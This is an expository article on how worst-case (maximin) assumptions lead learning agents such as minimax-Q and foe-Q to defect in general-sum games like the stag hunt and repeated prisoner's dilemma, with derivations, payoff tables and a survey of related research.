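# Worst-case assumptions about other players as a self-fulfilling cause of defection

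## Security levels, cooperation and the self-fulfilling claim

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Players may be people, firms, states or computer programs. One of the field's oldest pieces of advice, meant for a player who knows nothing about the others, is to take the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Computer scientists have built this advice into learning agents, programs that improve their choices by trial and error.

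An agent can choose as if every co-player (any other agent in the game, whatever its interests) will take the action that hurts the agent most. This worst-case assumption suits chess and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, it can lead the agent to turn down cooperation that would have benefited it. A co-player that learns from the refusal may then stop cooperating as well, and the agent ends up facing the hostility it had guarded against.

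### Two games with something to gain

Players of a zero-sum game divide a fixed total. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so both can do better or both can do worse. General-sum games are far more common. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found that very few came close to having a constant total.

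Two general-sum games are enough to show the problem. In each, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting protects a player or raises its payoff, but gives up the jointly better outcome. The payoffs come from *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011), which scales them from 0 to 1. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first and its partner's second.

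| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Both players do best when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

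Hughes and colleagues separate two reasons to defect. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it, and fear is present when mutual defection pays more than cooperating alone. The stag hunt contains only fear, because mutual defection pays 0.5 and cooperating alone pays 0, while exploiting a cooperator pays 0.75 and cooperating with it pays 1. The prisoner's dilemma contains both, so defection pays more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 0.2, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 0.6.

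### What a player can guarantee itself

The maximin strategy makes the worst-case assumption exact. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on multiagent systems, define it as the strategy that maximises a player's payoff when all the others do whatever harms that player most. The payoff it guarantees is the player's security level, or maximin value:

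$$v_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_{-i}} r_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the strategy of player $i$, which may involve chance, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else, and $r_i$ is the average payoff to player $i$. The formula can be read as a sequence in which the player commits to a strategy, the others see it (but not the outcome of any randomization), and they choose the response that hurts the player most. If they do anything else, the player still gets at least $v_i$.

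In the stag hunt, an agent that cooperates gets 0 if its partner defects, while an agent that defects gets 0.75 or 0.5. Mixing the two actions does not help, because any chance of cooperating lowers the average payoff against a defecting partner. The security level is therefore 0.5, and the maximin strategy is to defect. The same reasoning gives defection and a security level of 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

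An agent that put a probability on its partner's choice would reason differently. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the stag hunt cooperating then yields $p$ on average, and defecting yields $0.75p + 0.5(1-p)$. Cooperating is better when

$$p > 0.5 + 0.25p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 2/3.$$

The stag hunt's belief threshold is a 2/3 probability that the partner cooperates. Above it, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, and at exactly 2/3 the two actions tie. If an agent puts that probability at 0.9, its expected payoff is 0.9 from cooperating and 0.725 from defecting. The maximin rule still selects defection because it ignores probabilities. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, since defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.6 even if the agent is certain that its partner will cooperate.

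The rule is attractive because it requires so little. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call it sensible for a conservative player that wants to make no assumptions about the others, not even that they pursue their own interests. The player also doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich describe an agent whose first action yields 0.3 or 1, depending on what its partner does, and whose second yields 0 or 0.7. These payoffs are consistent with a pure contest, a game in which both players want exactly the same thing, and a mixture of the two. An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot tell which game it is in, but its security level is 0.3 in all three.

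In two-player zero-sum games, this caution does not lower a player's payoff against a competent opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides play as well as they can, each gets exactly its security level. An opponent who pursues its own interest in such a game therefore does the harm that the worst-case assumption predicts. In other games, pursuing one's own interest and harming the other player can require different actions. A stag hunter who knew that the other would cooperate and still defected would give up 0.25 of its own payoff to do damage. Crandall and Goodrich accordingly treat the security level as the minimum a good learner should get, and describe always playing the maximin strategy as typically undesirable, since much better compromises are usually available.

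Strictly, "minimax" reverses the order of the maximin formula, so the other players commit first, to hold the player's payoff down, and the player then chooses the best response. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the minimax value to measure how severely one player can punish another. With more than two players the maximin value can be lower than the minimax value, but with two players who may randomise they are always equal, so many writers swap the terms. Crandall and Goodrich use "minimax value" in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* for the floor that they later call the maximin value, and learning algorithms with "minimax" in their names usually compute a maximin strategy.

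### Playing again, and learning

In a single round of either game, the partner cannot react to what the agent does, because both choose at once. In a repeated game, the same players play round after round and can base each choice on what has happened so far. A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner does. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Repetition gives a player a reason to care about how its actions influence others. Crandall and Goodrich list three aims that a learner has to balance: limiting losses, choosing well given its current beliefs, and influencing what its partners do later. The maximin strategy serves only the first aim.

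To compare streams of payoffs, theorists usually discount the future by multiplying a payoff $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$. Constant defection brings 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later round, which is worth $1 + 0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is therefore worth more than constant defection when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. It is worth more than alternating between defection and cooperation only when $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3 (the stag hunt's belief threshold is the same number, but the two are unrelated). So a patient agent can have good reason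 to cooperate even though defection gives the higher payoff in any single round.

A Markov game has a set of states, such as the positions on a board. In each state, every player picks an action, and the combination determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. A repeated game is the special case with only one state. Littman brought the model into machine learning but confined himself to two players with directly opposed goals, and noted that this simplification makes it impossible to consider cooperation. He had hoped to add the general-sum case soon afterwards. Years later, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he reports that this case turned out to be extremely subtle and doubts whether it has a meaningful general solution.

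Q-learning is a standard method by which a single agent learns to act from experience. For each state $s$ and action $a$ the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward it will collect by taking $a$ now and choosing well from then on. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it blends the old estimate with the new evidence:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

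The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the latest experience counts. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable pace, and the environment stays the same. A co-player that is also learning breaks the last condition, because the same action earns different rewards as the co-player changes. Ordinary Q-learning contains no worst-case assumption. It treats the partner as part of the environment and estimates the value of cooperating from recent rewards. Littman's variant, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in the formula above with a security level.

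### The loop and its test

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He also describes two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, arms pile up, and the expectation helps to produce the war. Merton adds that the prophet later cites the course of events as proof of having been right.

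The claim about cautious agents has the same form, in four steps:

1. **Assumption.** The agent rates each action by the worst that its partner could do.
2. **Defection.** In a game like the stag hunt this rating favours defection, so the agent defects round after round.
3. **Reply.** The partner adapts to what it meets. Cooperating with a defector earns it 0 and defecting earns it 0.5, so it defects.
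4. **Apparent confirmation.** The agent's experience now consists of a partner that defects, which is what the agent assumed at the start.

A self-fulfilling prophecy requires more than these four things happening in order. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it come true, and at least some of those involved must misread the causation, thinking the outcome was there all along. Without that misreading, the pattern is only a convention. British drivers, for example, keep to the left because other British drivers do, and they know it. Two stag hunters who each defect because the other does, and who understand this, are likewise stuck in a bad convention.

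A program that follows a fixed maximin rule has no beliefs in the ordinary sense and would keep defecting whatever its partner did, so confirmation makes no difference to its behaviour. The misreading in step four matters for agents that estimate their partner's behaviour from experience, and for people who read the logs and conclude that the caution was justified.

The causal part of the claim is true if the partner would have cooperated had the agent done so. Biggs prefers a counterfactual of this kind to Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset. In his example, police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. Whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand may have no answer, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed had the police held off. Similarly, a learning partner may have no settled disposition before play begins for anyone to be wrong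 about. It is much easier to experiment on, however. Biggs describes how hard it is to manipulate what people believe, whereas a researcher can copy a program, restart it from the same point and change only the other agent's rule.

Applied to the repeated stag hunt, the test sorts partners as follows. The payoffs are the agent's, per round, once play has settled down.

| Partner | Agent always defects | Agent always cooperates | Status of the worst-case assumption |
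|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | Correct from the start |
| Always cooperates | 0.75 | 1 | False, and stays false |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.5 | 1 | Self-fulfilling |

An agent that always defects gets 0.5 a round against either a committed defector or a conditional cooperator. It sees the same run of mutual defection in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own record which of the two it has met.

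The self-fulfilling claim is easy to confuse with a weaker claim, that caution can mean giving up large gains. Shoham and Leyton-Brown construct a game in which one action yields 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on the other player, and the alternative yields 2 or 1. The maximin strategy chooses the alternative, which raises the guaranteed payoff slightly but risks forgoing 98. This argument does not depend on the other player reacting to anything.

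The other weaker claim is that caution is sometimes mistaken because it guards against something that was never likely. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019), which criticises the maximin criterion as extremely pessimistic outside zero-sum games, gives a game where a player's safe action guarantees 1 and her better action risks 0. She gets 0 only if her opponent answers the better action with a move that also hurts himself. Expecting that move is a poor forecast, but nothing in the example suggests that playing safe will bring it about. A mistaken assumption also need not lower a player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that wrongly expects the worst of an unconditional cooperator defects and earns 1 a round, instead of the 0.6 it would have earned by trusting the cooperator.

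## How minimax-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning treat a partner

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each action in each state, so in a stag hunt one number for cooperating covers both possible results, 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it defects. Minimax-Q, which Littman proposed in 1994, stores the two results separately and values the state at the most the agent can guarantee itself. Friend-or-foe Q-learning includes the same rule, called foe-Q, and an optimistic counterpart called friend-Q.

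### One round of minimax-Q

The agent's table has an entry $Q(s,a,o)$ for every state $s$, every action $a$ of its own and every action $o$ of the co-player. The entry estimates the reward from that combination plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The agent also keeps a value $V(s)$ for each state and a policy, which is a list of probabilities for its own actions. Littman starts every entry and every value at 1, makes all actions equally likely and sets the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1. Each round then has four steps:

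1. The agent draws an action from its policy for the current state. With a fixed probability, 0.2 in Littman's experiments, it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps gathering experience of all of them.
2. It observes the co-player's action $o$, its own reward $r$ and the new state $s'$.
3. It updates the one entry that matches what happened:
$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$
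4. It recomputes the policy and value of the state it has just left, and lowers $\alpha$ slightly:
$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

Step 4 is the maximin formula with table entries in place of payoffs. The agent solves it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under a set of inequalities. It finds the largest number $v$ for which some set of probabilities over its own actions gives an average of at least $v$ against each of the co-player's actions. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0 and the probabilities are one third each. In games where the players take turns, the agent doesn't need to randomise and can choose the action whose worst entry is highest.

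The worst case therefore determines both what the agent does now and, through $V(s')$, how much future reward it counts on. The second effect matters most in repeated games, where the reward for cooperating usually comes later.

In 1994, Littman had no proof that the table would converge. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, developed a convergence theory that covers two-player games, and Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended it. The theory requires the agent to experience every combination of state, own action and co-player's action infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that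 the table converges because the minimax update shrinks any error in it by at least the factor $\gamma$, on average over the random transitions. This argument doesn't depend on the co-player's payoffs, so the table also converges in a general-sum game, to what the agent could guarantee itself against a co-player trying to harm it.

Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified soccer game, a zero-sum game on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, froze them, and trained a new Q-learner to beat each one. The ordinary Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, because they moved predictably and the challengers learned to block them. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games, though a fully converged policy would have won at least half.

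Littman trained one policy with minimax-Q and another with Q-learning, both against an opponent that moved at random. When they played that opponent again, both won more than 99% of their games, but the Q-learning policy completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps and the minimax-Q policy only 6,500. The minimax-Q policy scored more slowly because it chose its moves as if it faced an ideal opponent.

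### Two rules for valuing a state

Early attempts to extend Q-learning to general-sum games relied on the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash-Q (1998) values each state at the agent's payoff in such an equilibrium, so it needs every player's rewards. A game can have several equilibria, and the agents may base their calculations on different ones. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) point out in their critical survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that Hu and Wellman's convergence results held only for two restricted classes of game. In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), Littman reinterpreted Nash-Q as two simpler rules, one for each class.

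| | Friend-Q | Foe-Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of a state** | $\max_{a,o} Q(s,a,o)$ | $\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a)Q(s,a,o)$ |
| **Co-player's assumed action** | Whatever helps the agent most | Whatever hurts the agent most |
| **Class of game** | One joint action gives every player its highest payoff | The game has a saddle point |

A saddle point is an equilibrium in which neither player is worse off if the other departs from it. Every equilibrium of a pure contest is a saddle point. In Markov games, the condition in the last row has to hold for the games formed by the table entries, and the convergence proof for Nash-Q requires it throughout learning. Shoham and colleagues consider this very restrictive and find it hard to name natural examples beyond pure contests and games in which all players receive the same payoff.

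The single-round stag hunt is such an example, and it belongs to both classes. Mutual cooperation gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the game. Mutual defection is a saddle point, since a player that switched to cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0 while the other would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Friend-Q finds the cooperative equilibrium, and foe-Q finds mutual defection. So even when foe-Q is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, it may not reach a good one. The prisoner's dilemma belongs only to the foe class, and its saddle point is also mutual defection.

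Whoever sets up the agent decides which rule applies. Rawat notes that friend-or-foe Q-learning always converges but requires each co-player to be labelled a friend or a foe beforehand. With several co-players, the agent maximises over the actions of its friends and minimises over those of its foes. Neither rule revises the label based on how the co-player behaves.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

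Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma if the partner responds to what the agent did before. Suppose, then, that the state is the last joint action, so the agent can tell whether either player has just cooperated or defected. That is enough memory to play tit-for-tat. Once foe-Q's table has converged, the state values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a)\left[r(a,o) + \gamma V(a,o)\right],$$

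where $V(a,o)$ is the value of the state that the joint action leads to. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the current state $s$. All four states must therefore have the same value $V$, and every entry in the table includes the same amount, $\gamma V$, for the future. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the maximin strategy. The agent is back in the single-round game, whose security level is 0.2:

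$$V = 0.2 + \gamma V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $V$ is 2, and the future contributes 1.8 to each entry.

| Foe-Q's entries in every state | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 | 2.0 |

Lasting cooperation is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$, three times the value that foe-Q assigns to any state. The entry for mutual cooperation is only 2.4 because it counts one round of cooperation followed by mutual defection forever. In this table, cooperating now never increases later payoffs. A longer memory would not help, because the equation has only one solution, and it is the same constant however many past rounds the state records.

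The value 2 is correct as the most the agent can guarantee itself, because a partner could defect forever. But it is a mistake to use it to predict what will follow a round of cooperation with a partner that may be playing tit-for-tat.

The same calculation for the repeated stag hunt gives every state a value of 5, compared with 10 for lasting cooperation. Mutual cooperation has the highest entry in the table, 5.5, so the agent has learned that it is the best result available in a round. The agent still defects, because cooperating alone is worth 4.5 and mutual defection is worth 5.

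### What the partner's conduct can change

Foe-Q does not use the partner's payoffs in its update or its value rule. If the stag hunt were changed so that defection was ruinous for the partner but the agent's own payoffs stayed the same, every entry in the agent's table would converge to the same number as before. The agent would still guard against defection, even though its partner had a strong reason to avoid it.

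The agent uses its partner's past actions only to select which entry to update. It doesn't count them, and the minimum in the value rule covers all the partner's possible actions, however rare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the entries that settle the policy are those in the "partner defects" column, which the agent revises only when its partner defects. If the partner defected often enough early on for those entries to converge and has cooperated ever since, each cooperative round updates the other column, and the agent's policy stays the same however long the cooperation lasts.

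Littman regarded this insensitivity as a strength. A converged minimax-Q agent should play the same way whatever opponent it trained against, and its fixed strategy does as well as possible against the worst opponent. He warned that an opponent can lead an agent that keeps adapting into a poor policy and then exploit it. That danger is real in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game the same insensitivity also prevents a well-meaning partner from influencing the agent.

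If a partner never defects, the agent lacks the experience that convergence requires, and the "partner defects" entries keep their initial values. Littman starts them all at 1, so cooperating and defecting look equally safe in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the choice depends on how the linear program breaks the tie. Littman discusses a related weakness in his 2019 retrospective. The opponent's behaviour limits which situations a minimax-Q agent encounters, so the agent may play extremely badly in unfamiliar ones later. He now prefers the guarantees of R-Max, an algorithm that assigns the highest possible reward to rarely visited states, which leads it to visit them.

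An agent can use the same table without assuming the worst. Shoham and colleagues describe a method by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier that weights the entries by an estimate $P(s,o)$ of the probability that the partner will choose $o$:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\sum_{o}P(s,o)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

The estimate is how often the partner has taken each action in the past. Claus and Boutilier considered only games in which all players receive the same payoff, but the formula also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, and the agent records these frequencies separately for each state and tries both actions often enough, its values converge to 6 after it has cooperated and 5.4 after it has defected, and it does best to cooperate in both cases. Foe-Q assigns the value 2 to all these states, although it has the same experience available.

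### Defection without pessimism

Friend-Q also defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but for the opposite reason. It assumes that its partner will help it reach the outcome with its highest payoff, in which it defects and the partner cooperates. If this happened in every round, each state would be worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Two friend-Q agents therefore defect against each other, and each receives 2 rather than the 10 in its table.

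Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, confirmed this by experiment. They also used the last joint action as the state and a discount factor of 0.9, but set the payoffs at 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. After 300,000 steps, both friend-Q and ordinary Q-learning had learned to always defect, which earned them 1 a round. They did not test foe-Q, but by the derivation above it would also defect with these payoffs, with a value of 10 in every state, compared with 30 for lasting cooperation.

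Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that an agent assumes the worst, since optimistic agents and agents with no assumption about their partner can also defect. The stag hunt is more informative because friend-Q cooperates there and foe-Q defects, and they differ only in what they assume about their partner.

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose Kant-Q, an algorithm that restricts friend-Q's maximum to the cases in which all players choose the same action. This removes the option of exploiting the partner, and two Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in the same experiment. However, a Kant-Q agent has no defence against a partner that reasons differently, and it neither detects nor punishes one that always defects.

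### The case against the rule, and a point in its favour

In his retrospective, Littman doubts that general-sum games have a meaningful general solution, and he regrets not saying more about them in the original paper. A later paper treated them in a way he finds unsatisfactory, and two more papers then pointed out its shortcomings. He thinks a clearer statement of what was already known might have saved people a lot of trouble, though he acknowledges that the field may have needed the argument. He names none of the three papers, but the description fits Nash-Q and the debate that led to friend-or-foe Q-learning.

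Shoham and colleagues accept minimax-Q for zero-sum games but call it "no longer well motivated" in general-sum games. They want designers to ask which learning strategy is best for an agent given the kinds of co-player it may meet. The maximin strategy is a good choice against a capable opponent in a zero-sum game, but in other games the best strategy depends on who the co-players are.

According to the same survey, the maximin strategy has an advantage over the Nash equilibrium because it prescribes an action. An equilibrium at best identifies when learning can stop. It does not determine how to act before then, or which equilibrium to choose when there are several. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so an agent advised to play an equilibrium could take either action. The maximin rule prescribes defection, but two agents that both follow it get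 half of what they would get by cooperating.

### Use and assessment in 2025 and 2026

Two recent extensions of the method cover only zero-sum games. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) considers games in which both players move simultaneously. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study games in which only one player can act in each state. They warn that learning in a complex game has to stop before the agent has explored every state, and that the resulting policy may then fail to guarantee the security levels implied by its table. They propose choosing the training experience so that the guarantee holds at least against a given set of opponent policies.

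Rawat's survey assesses whether learning rules are convergent and rational. A rule is convergent if its policy settles when it plays against copies of itself, and rational if it learns the best response to co-players whose policies have settled. Minimax-Q is convergent in zero-sum games but not rational, because it keeps to its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit.

One way to soften the rule is to limit how bad the worst case can be. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) models an adversarial co-player whose strategy stays close to the real one's, and adds a term that depends on the difference between the two. The real co-player's behaviour then matters again, because if it nearly always cooperates, a strategy close to its own must also cooperate most of the time.

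Another approach still assumes the worst case, but only over a list of possible partners. Shoham and colleagues had suggested this objective for designers who cannot say how likely each kind of co-player is. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) tried it on a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player's payoff was 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Their list had nine strategies, including tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection, and they also paired the agent with a copy of itself. During training, the procedure repeatedly shifted weight towards the partners against which the agent did worst.

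The resulting policy heavily favoured defection and guaranteed a total of 3 points, the highest guarantee of any method tested. Its largest shortfall from the best possible score with a given partner was 9 points. Two copies that always defect against each other fall short by the same amount, since each earns 3 points instead of the 12 that cooperation would have brought. Training had concentrated on the constant defector, which cut the agent off from cooperative partners, and Villin and colleagues report that the policy had not learned how to respond to them. A second method, which minimised the largest shortfall instead, reduced it to 3.79 points and still guaranteed 2.26. On 512 new partners similar to those on the list, however, the first policy had the best average score, 8.34 against 7.96 for the second method.

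The same cautious objective also produced good teammates. Villin and colleagues compared it with training on an even mix of partners in a cooking game, where two players deliver soup together and receive equal rewards. With a standard set of test partners, the cautious agents averaged about 274 points and those trained on the even mix averaged about 172. With the least helpful partner, they scored about 225 and 106, respectively. An agent in this game gains nothing by withholding help, so preparing for the worst partner taught it to deliver soup with an unhelpful one.

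## In which games caution means defection

Preparing for the worst partner made agents helpful in the cooking game, but the same objective made them defect in the three-round prisoner's dilemma. Which action is cautious depends on the payoffs. A symmetric game with two actions has four, which game theorists write as $R$ for the reward of mutual cooperation, $P$ for the punishment of mutual defection, $T$ for the temptation of defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone.

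Suppose a player always gains when its partner cooperates, so that $R > S$ and $T > P$. The worst case is then a defecting partner, whether the player cooperates, defects or mixes the two. The maximin choice therefore depends only on $S$, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and $P$, the payoff for defecting against one. It is defection when $P > S$, the condition that Hughes and colleagues call fear. Greed, the condition $T > R$, does not affect the choice.

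An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$ takes both conditions into account. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

$$p(R-T) + (1-p)(S-P) > 0.$$

The agent's belief about its partner has no effect on its choice if the two differences have the same sign, but can decide the choice if the signs differ.

| Game | Fear ($P > S$) | Greed ($T > R$) | Maximin action | Action with the higher expected payoff |
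|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Defect | Defect, whatever the belief |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Defect | Cooperate if the partner is likely enough to cooperate |
| Chicken | No | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate if the partner is likely enough to defect |
| Harmony | No | No | Cooperate | Cooperate, whatever the belief |

*Cooperating to show that you care* sorts situations of trust by the same two comparisons. A mother who leaves her child with a campmate faces a prisoner's dilemma if the campmate would much rather sleep and the child might fall into the fire when unattended. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift are playing Chicken because the worst outcome for both is that nobody shovels, so a driver who assumes the other won't shovel starts digging.

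### Where pessimism is the cause

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so pessimism does not cause defection. Now suppose the game is repeated with a discount factor of 0.9, and each player chooses between two plans for the whole game, tit-for-tat and constant defection. Two players who choose tit-for-tat get 6 each, and two constant defectors get 2 each. If they choose different plans, the defector gets 2.8 and the other gets 1.8. These totals have the same order as the payoffs in a stag hunt ($R > T > P > S$), so pessimism can cause defection in the repeated game, as it does for foe-Q.

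Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, varied pessimism while keeping the rest of the learning process fixed. Their learners estimate a whole distribution of future rewards for each action, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates only an average. A weight then exaggerates either the better or the worse part of that distribution. They started both learners at a 50% chance of cooperating in a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone. The two actions have the same average payoff against a partner who cooperates half the time, and neutral learners stayed at 50%. Optimistic pairs moved to mutual cooperation and pessimistic pairs to mutual defection.

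In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair ended in mutual defection, however optimistic or pessimistic it was. Bergerot and colleagues explain that optimism about the partner strengthens the incentive to cooperate only in the stag hunt. Their pessimists give bad results extra weight but don't consider only the worst case, so the effect does not depend on caution as extreme as the maximin rule. The results come from equations that average out randomness in learning, so individual runs of a learning program would be noisier.

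### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must decide whether to swerve. Swerving is the cooperative action. Crandall and Goodrich use these payoffs:

| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 0.33 | 0, 0 |

An agent that cooperates gets at least 0.33, its security level, while one that defects may get 0, so the maximin strategy is to cooperate. Two players who assume the worst therefore both cooperate and get 0.84 each. Their combined 1.68 is the highest total in the table.

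In Chicken, confidence that the other player will cooperate is more dangerous than caution. An agent that puts the probability of its partner cooperating at 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.9 from defecting and about 0.79 from cooperating, so it defects. If its partner reasons the same way, both get 0. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when the probability that the partner cooperates is below about 0.67, whereas in the stag hunt that probability has to be high enough.

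Crandall and Goodrich list minimax-Q among the algorithms that limit their losses but fail to cooperate with copies of themselves. This claim applies to games of conflicting interest as a whole, and Chicken is an exception. They judge compromises by the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their security levels. In Chicken, that outcome is mutual cooperation, where each player gains 0.51, and two minimax-Q players reach it.

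But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken. A partner that learns from experience can discover that defecting against an agent that always gives way yields 1 instead of 0.84. The agent then gets 0.33, the worst case it had assumed. Caution can therefore cause hostile conduct in Chicken too, because it makes exploitation safe. The cautious agent never defects, and in that round it does better by continuing to give way than by retaliating.

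### Complements and substitutes

Economists call aggression a strategic complement in the stag hunt, where one player's aggression makes the other's more attractive, and a strategic substitute in Chicken, where it makes the other's less attractive. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, cover both cases with one model. Each player acts as a hawk or a dove, and two doves get 0 each. A hawk receives $h$, which measures its hostility and may be negative, and loses $c$ if the other player is also a hawk. A dove that meets a hawk loses $d$.

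Acting as a hawk changes a player's payoff by $h$ against a dove and by $h + d - c$ against a hawk, where $d$ is the loss from being caught undefended and $c$ is the added loss from a mutual fight. An opponent's aggression therefore changes the gain from acting as a hawk by $d - c$. Aggression by one side is a complement to aggression by the other if $d > c$ and a substitute for it if $d < c$.

Very hostile players act as hawks and very peaceful ones as doves, whoever they face. Baliga and Sjöström call the players in between moderates. When actions are strategic complements, as in the stag hunt, moderates want to match the other player's action. When they are strategic substitutes, as in Chicken, moderates want to do the opposite. Either kind of game can become a prisoner's dilemma if both players are so hostile that each does better as a hawk whatever the other does.

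In this model, a worst-case assumption can change the behaviour of moderates, but not that of very hostile or very peaceful players. Whatever a player does, the worst case is that the other acts as a hawk, so a maximin player acts as a hawk when $h$ exceeds $c - d$. In the first kind of game below, where aggression is a complement, this threshold separates moderates from very peaceful players, so the assumption turns every moderate into a hawk. In the second, where aggression is a substitute, the threshold separates moderates from very hostile players, so the assumption turns every moderate into a dove.

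| | Complements ($d > c$) | Substitutes ($c > d$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderates** | $c-d < h < 0$ | $0 < h < c-d$ |
| **Against a dove they prefer to be** | Doves | Hawks |
| **Against a hawk they prefer to be** | Hawks | Doves |
| **Under the worst-case assumption they are** | Hawks | Doves |

In a game of complements, moderates do not want to attack a peaceful neighbour, but a worst-case assumption about that neighbour makes them aggressive. In a game of substitutes, moderates are opportunists who would attack a neighbour they expected to back down, so the same assumption restrains them. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, note that uncertainty can promote peace in a game of substitutes by restraining greed.

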